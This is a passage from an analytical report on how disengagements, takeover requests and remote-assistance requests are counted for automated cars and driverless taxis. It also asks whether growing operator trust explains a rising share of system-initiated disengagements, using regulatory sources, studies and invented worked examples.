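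A carmaker can also change the number of withdrawals by changing how the car monitors the driver. The Model 3s in the study had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to check attention. If a later update used the camera for this, the car could detect drivers who hold the wheel while looking at a phone, and withdrawals might rise even if people drove the same way as before.

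Reminders are a poor measure of inattention. Russell and colleagues lent cars from five makers to 120 drivers for four weeks each and examined 449 requests to put hands on the wheel or steer. In 331 of them (74%), the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers often made no visible response. Counting every alert as a system-initiated disengagement would greatly inflate the share attributed to the system, because many alerts did not require the driver to take over.

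### Separating newer software from more experienced drivers

Owners usually receive software updates as they gain experience, so either could explain a fall in takeovers over a year of ownership. Mueller and colleagues list twelve software versions that ran on their cars during the study, but they did not analyse the differences between them. Each driver had the car for only a month, so most of the change in that time probably came from learning, though an update partway through could have affected some drivers.

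Suppose that drivers take over the following number of times per 1,000 miles:

| | New driver | Experienced driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old software | 20 | 14 |
| New software | 15 | 10.5 |

An owner who starts with the old software and gains experience while it improves goes from 20 takeovers to 10.5. These two numbers are not enough to determine how much of the fall came from the software. Separating the effect of the software from that of experience requires comparing drivers with equal experience on different versions (20 and 15), or new and experienced drivers on the same version (20 and 14). Even then, later buyers may differ from early ones.

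Drivers who are new to a system also test it in ways that they soon stop doing. In Russell and colleagues' study, the time drivers took to put their hands back on the wheel after an alert seemed to fall by about 10% per week. But the trend disappeared when the researchers removed four cases from the first week in which drivers had deliberately kept their hands off the wheel to see what would happen.

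Updates can bring this behaviour back. Some of the Tesla users Nordhoff interviewed tested the limits of a new release or stopped using the automation for a while because the release had bugs. Takeovers could therefore rise just after an update, even if the update improved the car. Comparing the week before an update with the week after would keep the driver's experience nearly constant, but the second week would include this burst of testing.

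Experience also affects where people use the automation. Russell and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to switch it on in rain or dense traffic and more likely to use it on interstates. Drivers also said they learned to use the speed control better once they understood its limits. Takeovers per mile will fall if owners learn to avoid the places where the automation works poorly, even if the software doesn't improve. The rate may rise despite better software if owners become bolder and start using it on difficult streets.

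The more recent data do not settle this. Wang and Zhou's dataset includes city driving, but it consists of 20-second clips around takeovers. It omits the miles driven between takeovers, so it cannot be used to calculate a takeover rate for each driver or software version. Wang and Zhou also do not analyse software versions or months of ownership.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) discusses figures Tesla publishes on miles between collisions for FSD (Supervised), its current Level 2 system for city streets and highways. The paper argues that a safety case should also use interventions as an early indicator. Collision figures cannot replace interventions here, because a driver who takes over in time prevents the collision that would have revealed the problem.

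### Takeover requests at Level 3

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for approving Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The system must issue one when it approaches a planned limit, such as the end of the motorway, and when something unexpected happens that it cannot handle. If the user does not respond, the car may begin stopping, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. A severe failure can shorten that time.

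The system must also check that the user is available to take over. A user who is watching a film counts as available, but if the user is asleep or has left the seat, the system must issue a transition demand. Fewer kinds of inattention therefore lead the system to withdraw than at Level 2.

The regulation requires a recorder that logs each transition demand and its reason, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. It also logs when the user switches the system off or overrides it by steering. Level 3 cars approved under these rules therefore store almost all the data needed to calculate a system share. Some entries would need careful interpretation. For example, a user can trigger a transition demand by pressing the brake without holding the wheel.

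However, the regulation leaves access to the recorded data to national law and does not require carmakers to publish it. There may be no public data over time on whether the system or the driver initiates Level 3 takeovers, so it remains unknown whether the share initiated by the system changes as these cars mature.

There is reason to expect the system-initiated share of takeovers to fall as Level 3 software improves. Suppose that, over some distance and excluding planned exits, a Level 3 system requests 30 takeovers and users take over another 10 times because they feel like driving. The system share is 75%. If better software cuts the requests to 10 and users feel like driving as often as before, the share drops to 50%. At Level 2, better software could raise the system share, because it mainly removes the mistakes that make attentive drivers step in.

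A carmaker could also turn a Level 2 system into a Level 3 one with an update and new approval. The share of disengagements initiated by the system would probably jump as soon as users stopped watching the road, even if the car drove exactly as before.

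## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff for help

A driverless taxi has no supervisor on board who could act before the automation does. California has allowed companies to test and deploy such cars since April 2018, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026). Waymo, which leads the American market, had about 3,000 driverless taxis in February 2026, making more than 400,000 trips a week.

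People in remote centres still help these cars, mostly by giving advice while the system keeps driving. Most of this help involves no disengagement, because automated mode doesn't end. The car's request for help is the nearest equivalent of a system-initiated disengagement.

### A blocked road, step by step

Suppose that a Waymo car approaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software cannot tell which lane is closed. Waymo (2024) uses a scene like this to explain what its remote staff do. More detail became public in 2026, after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for the driverless truck company Aurora, and Markey's office published the other companies' letters in the same file. With Waymo's letter, one can reconstruct the sequence:

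1. The system detects that it cannot proceed, or that it could use more context.
2. It slows down or stops if the road ahead requires it, and goes on making its own driving decisions while it waits.
3. It sends a request, which goes to a free agent with the right certification for that kind of problem.
4. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video.
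5. The agent answers, for example by indicating that a lane is closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or proposing a path.
6. The system checks the advice against current conditions and then follows, delays or rejects it.
7. The car drives on, and the agent becomes available for another request.

The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and most requests never reach step 5 because the system resolves its question before the agent replies. As an example of step 6, Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

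In this example, the system contacts remote staff and controls the driving throughout. A test driver on board might well have taken over and steered around the cones before the software determined how to proceed, which would have been a human-initiated disengagement.

### Advice, remote driving and a takeover on the spot

*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance by who performs the driving task. A remote driver usually has a steering wheel and pedals and controls the car over a video link. A remote assistant may suggest waypoints, choose between paths that the car proposes, or correct perception errors, such as the detection of an obstacle that is not there. Network delays matter much more for remote driving, because the driver has to react to traffic through the link.

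A person can also go to the car. Waymo tells passengers that if the car cannot continue by itself, a roadside team will arrive within a few minutes and a member will get into the driver's seat.

| | What the person does | Who drives | Does automated mode end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path | The system | No |
| Remote driving | Controls the car over a network link | A person elsewhere | Yes |
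| Takeover on the spot | Gets into the driver's seat | A person in the car | Yes |

Only the last two rows describe disengagements. A disengagement is system-initiated if the car had already stopped and asked for help, but human-initiated if, for example, a police officer gets into a car that would otherwise have driven on.

Tesla's remote staff usually give advice or send simple commands, but as a last resort they can drive a stopped car at up to 10 mph. Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but its letter describes a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. This seems closer to remote driving than to advice because the agent chooses the movement. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote the letter, so the tool had not affected who initiated disengagements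 up to then.

### Who can start contact

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 4 February 2026. His *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) reports nearly 200 million miles without a human behind the wheel but does not mention remote assistance. At the hearing, Waymo disclosed that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

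The evidence on who can start contact therefore comes from the letter to Markey and Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), both dated 17 February. In both, Waymo states that remote agents do not continuously monitor the cars, that they respond to requests from the system, and that the system can reject their advice. These are Waymo's claims about itself, but an outside audit gives them some support. In 2025 the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving, and Waymo reports that the programme met the industry's guidelines.

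At other companies, passengers or remote staff can sometimes start the contact or change what the car does. Tesla's passengers can ask for help. At Motional, a remote agent may direct a car to move or stop in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, refers in its letter to the rate at which its remote team "initiates sessions". This could mean that staff start the contact, but it may only be loose wording, since the company also describes its agents as approving or suggesting driving choices.

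### No company publishes how often its cars ask for help

Markey asked the seven companies how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what proportion of those sessions changed the car's driving plan. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so there are no public figures from these companies for calculating a rate or its trend.

Waymo wrote that improvements to its system had "materially reduced" requests per mile over time, but it gave no starting rate, current rate or period. It keeps detailed metrics by city and time of day but treats them as trade secrets. May Mobility objected that the companies' numbers aren't comparable. This is a good argument against ranking companies, since each decides when its cars ask for help, but a company could still publish its own trend.

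Such a trend would be hard to interpret even for a single company. Waymo's cars send some requests when the system could confidently proceed without help. If engineers raised the level of uncertainty at which a car asks for help, requests per mile would fall even if its driving did not improve. Many requests also resolve without an answer, so the total could fall while the number that need one stays the same.

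About 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026, a change the company attributes to better lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. Because these are shares of all interactions, the total could have risen or fallen. For example, there might have been 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 of them involving obstacles. If the other 10 had stayed constant, the total over the same distance would have fallen to about 11 by 2026. If the 90 obstacle cases had stayed constant instead, the total would have risen to 1,500. Motional's explanation makes a fall more likely.

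Staffing gives only a loose upper limit on how many answers agents give per trip. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, which is 11,760 agent-hours a week, or 1.8 minutes per trip. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents worked without a pause, they could give about 3.5 answers per trip. The real number must be lower, because agents take breaks, wait for requests and do other work, such as checking whether a car is clean. It could be one answer per trip or one per hundred trips.

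### Why removing the driver raises the system share

One could compare driverless taxis with supervised cars by treating each request for help as a system-initiated disengagement. The system-initiated share of disengagements would then jump as soon as the company removed the driver.

For example, suppose a supervised car initiates 20 disengagements over some distance and its test driver initiates 80. The company then removes the driver and leaves the software unchanged. Of the 80 situations where the driver would have stepped in, the car now handles 60 by itself, asks for help in 15 and makes a mistake that nobody prevents in 5.

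| | With a test driver | Without a driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System disengages or asks for help | 20 | 35 |
| Driver takes over | 80 | 0 |
| Car makes a mistake and nobody steps in | 0 | 5 |
| System share | 20% | 100% |

The share rises from 20% to 100%, although the car drives no better and nobody trusts it more. The 60 situations that the car handled were previously counted as unnecessary takeovers and now count as ordinary driving. The share excludes the five mistakes.

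Removing the driver shows that the company relies on the car, and presumably reflects its engineers' confidence in it. But the company makes that decision once for each service, and the share then stays close to 100% whether confidence grows or collapses. Waymo's remote agents, for example, could not take the wheel even if they all lost faith in the cars. A high share is therefore not evidence that trust has risen.

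Remote agents' responses to requests for help might show how much they rely on the cars. When a Motional car stops at an unfamiliar obstruction, it sends an agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or answer with a different one. If agents approve more plans over time, they may trust the proposals more, or the proposals may have improved. Distinguishing between these explanations would require showing agents plans of the same quality at different times, and the companies have not published even the approval rates.

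### Construction zones that the cars entered

A driverless taxi can ask remote staff for help only if it detects that it needs help. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called the cars an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

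Two incidents came just before the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

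The passages these outlets quote from the DMV's statement describe where the cars went in the November incidents, but not whether the cars contacted remote staff for help.

Waymo said that seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the company as saying that the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the June recall followed 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May.

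If the system did not recognise the construction zone, it would not have requested help with it. If it recognised the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard, an answer would probably have come too late. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds, and according to Waymo's letter, remote assistance is not designed for real-time collision avoidance. Remote staff therefore probably played no part before the cars entered the lanes in May, though the cars could have contacted them afterwards. The November incidents were similar and may have had the same cause.

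In another incident in May, passenger Elliot Slade saw construction signs, flashing lights and police ahead while his Waymo sped up and drove through a construction zone. A test driver who saw the same things would almost certainly have braked, and under California's old rules the company would probably have reported a human-initiated disengagement. With no driver to brake, the car kept going until it left the highway. If the car sent no request for help, an analysis of assistance requests would not include the event.

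Remote staff can also give the wrong answer when the system asks for help. Markey's office describes an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The system can reject bad advice, but that did not prevent this mistake. A count of help requests would not distinguish this case from one in which the advice was good.

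After the November ban, Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Because a person in the car can again intervene before the system does, the share of freeway disengagements initiated by the system will probably fall, even if the software is the same as before the ban and the specialists trust it as much as ever.

### What California will record about human intervention

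California's 2026 rules require immobilisation reports from driverless tests. The California DMV explains that "manual intervention" in these reports includes a person driving a car that has manual controls, and a remote driver supporting a car that has none. The reports should therefore help researchers find on-site takeovers and some remote driving. They probably won't yield a rate of assistance requests, because the explanation does not mention cars that receive advice and drive on by themselves.

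California also lets emergency officials intervene when a car's system has detected nothing wrong. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), each driverless car has had to have a two-way voice link since 1 July 2026 so that officials nearby can speak to a remote operator. The company must also answer its emergency phone line within 30 seconds. If officials send a message marking an area as closed, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

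Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, extends these duties, mostly from 1 July 2028. It responds to concern about driverless cars obstructing emergency crews. In March 2026, for example, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped sideways in the road during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

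Under the new law, remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, but this rule may not affect them, because they advise the system and don't drive. Companies must also send a local technician immediately when a car is immobilised or blocks traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to drive the car away or tow it, so more stops may end with a person taking over at the scene.

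Companies will have to record immobilisations, obstructions, crashes and requests from emergency officials, among other events, and send the records to the DMV every quarter. The DMV must publish summary statistics for each company. The required records do not include routine requests from the cars to remote staff, so the frequency of these requests may still not be public after 2028. But if the published statistics separate immobilisations from officials' requests, they could give a first indication of how often people outside the car start an intervention. Researchers would still need to match records of the same event, because a car that stops across a junction may lead to both an immobilisation record and a call from the police.

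## Whether operator trust explains a rising system share

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel whose trust could delay a takeover, so trust can explain a rising system share only in cars that a test driver or an owner supervises. The explanation has three premises:

1. As a system matures, it performs more reliably, and operators come to trust it.
2. Operators who trust the car wait longer before taking over.
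3. While they wait, the system has more chances to act first, so it initiates a larger share of disengagements.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with an intention between them. A person who trusts the car may still not leave it in control because of company instructions, a heavy workload or confidence in their own driving. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", so the second premise needs its own evidence even if the first is true.

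Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, which is overreliance and can lead people to monitor automation badly, from disuse, which is the neglect of automation that would have helped. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

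Reliance is justified when trust matches what the automation can do, a match that Lee and See call good calibration. A test driver with well-calibrated trust leaves the car in control when it will handle the situation or give a warning in time, and takes over when it will do neither. A rising system share could come from justified reliance or from overreliance.

### Waiting for a warning that may not come

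Suppose that a car with unchanged software meets 100 difficult situations that all require someone to act. In 40 of them, the system would detect the problem and hand over in time if the operator waited. In the other 60, it would never notice. The numbers are invented, and the third operator is one who has learned to tell the two kinds of situation apart:

| | Wary operator | Trusting operator | Selective operator |
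| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts first in the 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Acts first in the 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Human-initiated disengagements | 80 | 55 | 65 |
| System-initiated disengagements | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| System share | 11% | 31% | 28% |

With the same car, the trusting operator has nearly three times the system share of the wary one and twice as many missed situations. Most of the rise in the share comes from waiting in the 40 situations where a warning would arrive, which does no harm if the warning leaves enough time. All of the additional missed situations come from waiting in the other 60. The selective operator's share is only three percentage points below the trusting operator's, so the share is almost useless for judging whether people rely on the car too much.

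Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that differs between parts of a system. The selective operator has this kind of trust. For example, they trust the car's checks on its own sensors but not its forecasts of what a cyclist will do.

The example also gives a way to test the trust explanation with ordinary counts. If $a$ is the fraction of the 40 situations in which the operator acts first, and $b$ is the same fraction for the 60, then

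$$S=40(1-a),\qquad H=40a+60b,\qquad S+H=40+60b$$

where $S$ and $H$ are the system-initiated and human-initiated disengagements. Greater trust lowers $a$, $b$ or both. It can therefore raise $S$, but it can't raise the total, and $H$ has to fall by at least as much as $S$ rises. Real operators also take over in situations that the car would have handled. Trust should reduce those takeovers as well, which makes $H$ fall further.

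Greater trust alone doesn't seem to explain the rise in the system-initiated rate for Waymo's cars in 2016. If it did, the human-initiated rate should have fallen by at least as much as the system-initiated rate rose that year, but it hardly changed. This comparison isn't conclusive, because drivers may have stopped taking over just before safe handovers. Waymo's simulation filter would have kept those takeovers out of its reports anyway, so the reported rate wouldn't have shown the change.

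### Does reliable performance build trust?

The first premise is the best supported of the three. Lee and See name three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Test drivers may know more about process than ordinary owners do, and they hear from colleagues how the cars are performing. Their trust could therefore change after a briefing about a new release, before they have driven with it.

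In several experiments that Lee and See review, trust changed a great deal with the automation's capability for some people and rather little for others. They use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If drivers' trust has poor resolution, a car could become ten times as reliable and their trust might hardly change.

Recent experiments mostly test the premise in reverse, by making the automation fail. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 50 people who each took four drives of about five minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. Partway through every drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In two of the drives, an on-screen warning to brake appeared once the car was less than five seconds from a collision, and in the other two there was no warning.

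The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards. Ratings changed significantly on 10 of the 12 trust questions, though two of those changes were negligible in size. The study had no comparison group that drove without failures, so some of the drop could come from using a simulator with a screen for a windscreen. But a drop this large is hard to attribute to the equipment alone.

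The participants had clearly come to think less of the automation, but the evidence that they also wanted to drive more is weaker. The share who agreed that they would rather keep manual control on every occasion rose from 50% to 66%, though the change in the ratings was not statistically significant. Lee and See describe this gap between attitude and intention.

The warnings affected trust more than the amount of traffic did. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 4.66 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. A company that adds warnings will raise the system share directly, because the car acts first more often, and it may also raise trust. Trust and the system share could therefore rise together even if trust had no effect on when drivers took over.

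Correa-Jullian and colleagues report only ratings and leave reaction times and collisions for later work. They suggest that the number of takeovers per participant could indicate changes in trust. Using that measure here would be circular, because the question is whether trust changes the number of takeovers.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) argues that later choices to delegate and monitor are stronger evidence of reliance than favourable ratings. In its example, a car can converse with its driver, and a good conversation after a driving failure could restore the driver's acceptance before the car drives any better. A survey taken at that point would record a recovery in trust even though the car's performance had not improved.

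### Does trust make operators wait?

Dixit and colleagues tried to test the second premise with the reaction times in California's first reports. The average was 0.83 seconds for 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds for 487 at Mercedes-Benz. They compared these averages with an earlier study of braking, in which drivers took 0.82 seconds in a test vehicle and about 0.27 seconds longer in a car they owned. They expect reactions to slow in the same way once people own automated cars.

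At both Google and Mercedes-Benz, reaction times tended to be longer when the company had accumulated more automated miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. The correlations were statistically significant but weak, at 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz. Squaring them shows that mileage accounts for only 2.6% of the variation in reaction times at Google and 1.5% at Mercedes-Benz.

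The slope of the trend is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the reaction times, which was 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 at Mercedes-Benz. An increase of one standard deviation in accumulated miles therefore went with reactions that were slower by

$$0.161\times0.53\approx0.09\text{ s}\quad\text{and}\quad0.122\times0.90\approx0.11\text{ s}$$

respectively. At Mercedes-Benz the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which for a quantity that can't be negative implies a long tail of slow responses. A few slow ones in the later months could produce a correlation of this size.

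The mileage is also totaled by company rather than by driver, so someone hired in the last month of the reporting period would have the highest accumulated mileage in the data despite having the least experience. If the companies hired as they expanded, slower reactions could reflect newer drivers, who may have had less time to develop trust.

A more basic difficulty is that California defined reaction time as the period between the alert and the moment the driver assumed control, so unprompted takeovers have no reaction time. Dixit and colleagues' figures therefore show how quickly drivers responded to an alert, while the second premise is about how long they wait before intervening without one. A driver could wait patiently while the car hesitates at a junction and still take over immediately when an alert sounds.

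Later re-analyses haven't resolved this. Song and colleagues report that estimates of the average reaction time range from 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, and that Dinges and Durisek (2019) placed it between the average braking reaction times of car drivers (1.13 seconds) and motorcyclists (0.60 seconds). A stable average over pooled data is little evidence of whether each driver reacted more slowly over time. Song and colleagues found reaction times only in the 2015 to 2017 reports, so later reports can't be used to extend the series.

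Trust could also delay a takeover by making the driver look at the road less and notice the problem late. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, links higher trust to less attention to monitoring. Inattention would raise the system share, as patience does, but it would lead to more missed situations than patience because a driver who isn't looking can't tell which situations need them.

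Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, examined this in two groups of drivers with partial automation. The first group drove their own cars for a year. The researchers compared moments when automated steering and speed control were both on with moments when the same driver had them available but switched off, matching the two for speed, weekday and time of day. The odds that a driver was doing something visually or manually distracting were 1.8 times as high with the automation on. For example, if drivers did such things 40% of the time without automation, they would do them about 55% of the time with it.

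The second group, who had borrowed their cars for four weeks, showed no such tendency and were more likely to do other things while driving manually. Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers pass through a novelty phase, in which they test the automation and may not trust it, then a phase in which overreliance can develop, and finally an experienced phase in which inattention or drowsiness may appear. These phases fit the trust explanation well, but they come from comparing different people with different cars, and Dunn and colleagues also sampled the two groups differently. People who pay for automation may be more willing to use their phones with it from the first day.

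Slower responses needn't involve trust, either. Dunn and colleagues cite experiments by Young and Stanton in which drivers with more automation had less to do and responded to an unexpected failure 1 to 1.5 seconds later. They attribute this to mental underload, where a task demands so little effort that performance suffers. Underload might slow a driver who distrusts the car just as much.

A 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman suggests the opposite. They measured people's general tendency towards complacency about automation and then asked them to monitor an automated system. Lee and See report that when the system's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores detected 18.7%. They think that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do. If so, a group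 of trusting test drivers could have a lower system share than a group of wary ones. But the experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show what happens when one person's trust grows.

### Does waiting let the system act first?

Suppose that, after a hazard becomes visible, the operator would take over after time $d$ and the system would raise an alert after time $s$. The system acts first if $s<d$, provided both would happen before it is too late. More trust increases $d$, but this helps the system act first only if it was going to raise an alert anyway.

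In the invented example, the trusting operator would have to wait about 1.9 seconds longer than the wary one before taking over, assuming that the alerts in the 40 detectable situations are spread evenly over the first five seconds. The wary operator, who lets the system act first in 10 of the 40, takes over after 1.25 seconds, and the trusting operator, who lets it act first in 25, takes over after about 3.1 seconds. A car at 40 mph travels about 34 metres in the extra time.

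An extra delay of 0.1 seconds, roughly the size of the effect in Dixit and colleagues' data, would move fewer than one of the 40 situations from the operator to the system. If unprompted takeovers slowed by no more than reactions to alerts did, trust would have had very little effect on the share. The share would be more sensitive to delay if the system's alerts usually came just after its drivers' takeovers, but nobody has published the distribution of $s$ for a test fleet.

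For some failures, known as silent failures, $s$ is infinite because the system never detects them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) simulates one in which the car overtakes on a two-lane road without detecting a motorcyclist, and hits the motorcycle unless the participant intervenes. Any disengagement that prevents the collision has to be human-initiated, however patient the participant is.

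Besides trust, the driver's awareness of the situation matters. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays designed to help drivers anticipate trouble during silent failures. Its statistical models suggest that the displays affected takeovers partly by changing drivers' awareness. A company that improved its displays might therefore see earlier takeovers and a lower system share, even if drivers trusted the car as much as before.

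On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Neither the system nor the driver acted in time. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it then held back its response for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms.

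The driver had repeatedly looked at her phone during the trip. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. On a disengagement form, this would be a system-initiated event if the alert counted as the disengagement, or a human-initiated one if the steering did. In the invented example, it would be one of the missed situations, which the form does not record.

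The crash shows that a driver's inattention and a system's late detection can coincide, but not how much of the inattention came from trust. The Board connected the driver's distraction with automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automation less closely when it usually works. It also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Uber had recently reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, so no colleague was in the car to notice the phone.

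### What the rival explanations predict

Five other changes could raise the system share as a test programme matures. The table gives the most likely direction of each effect per mile, if nothing else changes:

| Explanation | System-initiated | Human-initiated | Reaction time after an alert | Missed failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators trust the car more | Up | Down by at least as much | Longer if they watch the road less | Up or unchanged |
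| The car detects its own faults better | Up | Down or unchanged | Little change | Down |
| Engineers repair errors that people notice | Little change | Down | Little change | Down or unchanged |
| The company moves to harder routes | Up | Usually up | Either direction | Usually up |
| Drivers receive instructions to wait | Up | Down | Little change | Up or unchanged |
| The company reports fewer takeovers | Unchanged | Down on paper only | Unchanged | Unchanged |

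Better self-monitoring by the system is the hardest explanation to distinguish from justified reliance. If the wary operator stays just as wary but faster alerts let the system act first in 25 of the 40 detectable situations, the result is 65 human-initiated disengagements, 25 system-initiated ones and 10 missed situations. These figures match the selective operator's, so no one could tell from annual counts whether the driver has learned when to wait or the car warns sooner.

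Engineers could distinguish a change in $s$ from a change in $d$ by running the old and new monitoring software on the same recordings. If the new version raises its alerts earlier, the change is in $s$. If the alerts come at the same time but drivers now act later in comparable situations, the change is in $d$. A software update should also affect all drivers at once, including those who joined that week, while trust that comes from experience should build gradually and vary between drivers.

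A more sensitive monitor can raise the system share while trust falls. Suppose it checks 10,000 stretches of road, 40 of which contain a fault that it can detect. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 9,960, there will be about 100, more than twice the number of real faults. Each false alarm that ends automated mode counts towards the system share. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and blame designers who set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the real condition is. Uber's one-second delay was meant to avoid false alarms, but it left almost no time to respond to a real emergency.

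The system-initiated rate can also change while the monitor stays the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that changes to the machine-learning driving software alter which failures a separate safety subsystem has to handle. An update that produces more implausible paths, for example, might trigger more alerts from the same monitor.

The most common rival explanation is probably that engineers repair the errors that people notice. Each takeover gives engineers a recorded failure to work on, so they may fix the errors that lead to human-initiated disengagements, while failures that nobody noticed stay in the software. In the invented example, suppose engineers fix 30 of the 60 undetectable errors and the wary operator behaves as before. Human-initiated disengagements fall from 80 to 55, as they do with the trusting operator. But system-initiated ones stay at 10 instead of rising to 25, so the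 system share rises to 15%, and missed situations fall to 5 instead of rising to 20.

If the share rises only because $H$ has fallen, growing trust explains the rise no better than software fixes do. To help distinguish the two, engineers could replay the situations behind old takeovers with the new software and see whether the error recurs. They could also put newly trained drivers in the improved car. If the newcomers take over as rarely as colleagues with a year of experience, accumulated trust can't be the main reason for the fall in $H$.

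Moving to harder routes should raise the total rate of disengagements, which greater operator trust can't do. It would raise the system-initiated share only if the new roads increase the problems the software can detect more than those the driver can see. Tall buildings that block satellite signals could do this, because the software can detect that it has lost its position while the car still seems to the driver to be driving normally. More cyclists would probably lower the share.

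Reaction times aren't a reliable test of operator trust either, because they also vary with the road. Song and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Li that found quicker takeovers on local roads and freeways. Having the same drivers repeat a fixed route every month would remove most of this variation, though roadworks and traffic would still change.

New instructions to test drivers can change the figures in almost the same way as growing trust. If a company that had told its drivers to disengage at any doubt later told them to wait for an alert unless danger was immediate, the wary operator could produce the trusting operator's 55, 25 and 20 without trusting the car. Unlike a change in trust, the new instructions would take effect on a particular date and for experienced and new drivers alike, and surveys taken before and after that date should show little change in what drivers expect of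 the car. Researchers would need the instructions, which disengagement reports don't contain.

If a company reports fewer takeovers only because its reporting has changed, the vehicle's own log of every exit from automated mode will show the same number as before. Anyone with access to the logs can rule out this explanation more easily than the other alternatives, but it is nearly impossible to rule out without them. Pooled shares also change with the mix of companies testing, so all of these checks have to follow one company at a time.

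Missed failures would be the most informative column in the table, because they should fall with better self-monitoring and may rise with trust. They are also the hardest to count, since collision reports include only the most serious ones, and most collisions don't involve a missed failure. Of the 168 California crashes that Song and colleagues studied, 62% were rear-end collisions, and in 41% the automated car had stopped.

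About 24% of the crash sequences, or some 40 crashes, included a disengagement, and a collision immediately followed 68% of these disengagements. Some of the disengagements were probably late takeovers like the one in Tempe. In others, the driver may have taken over because another vehicle was about to hit the car, so researchers would have to read each report to find the failures that both driver and system had missed. Recordings of near misses would give a larger sample, but only the companies have them.

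### When experience makes operators act sooner

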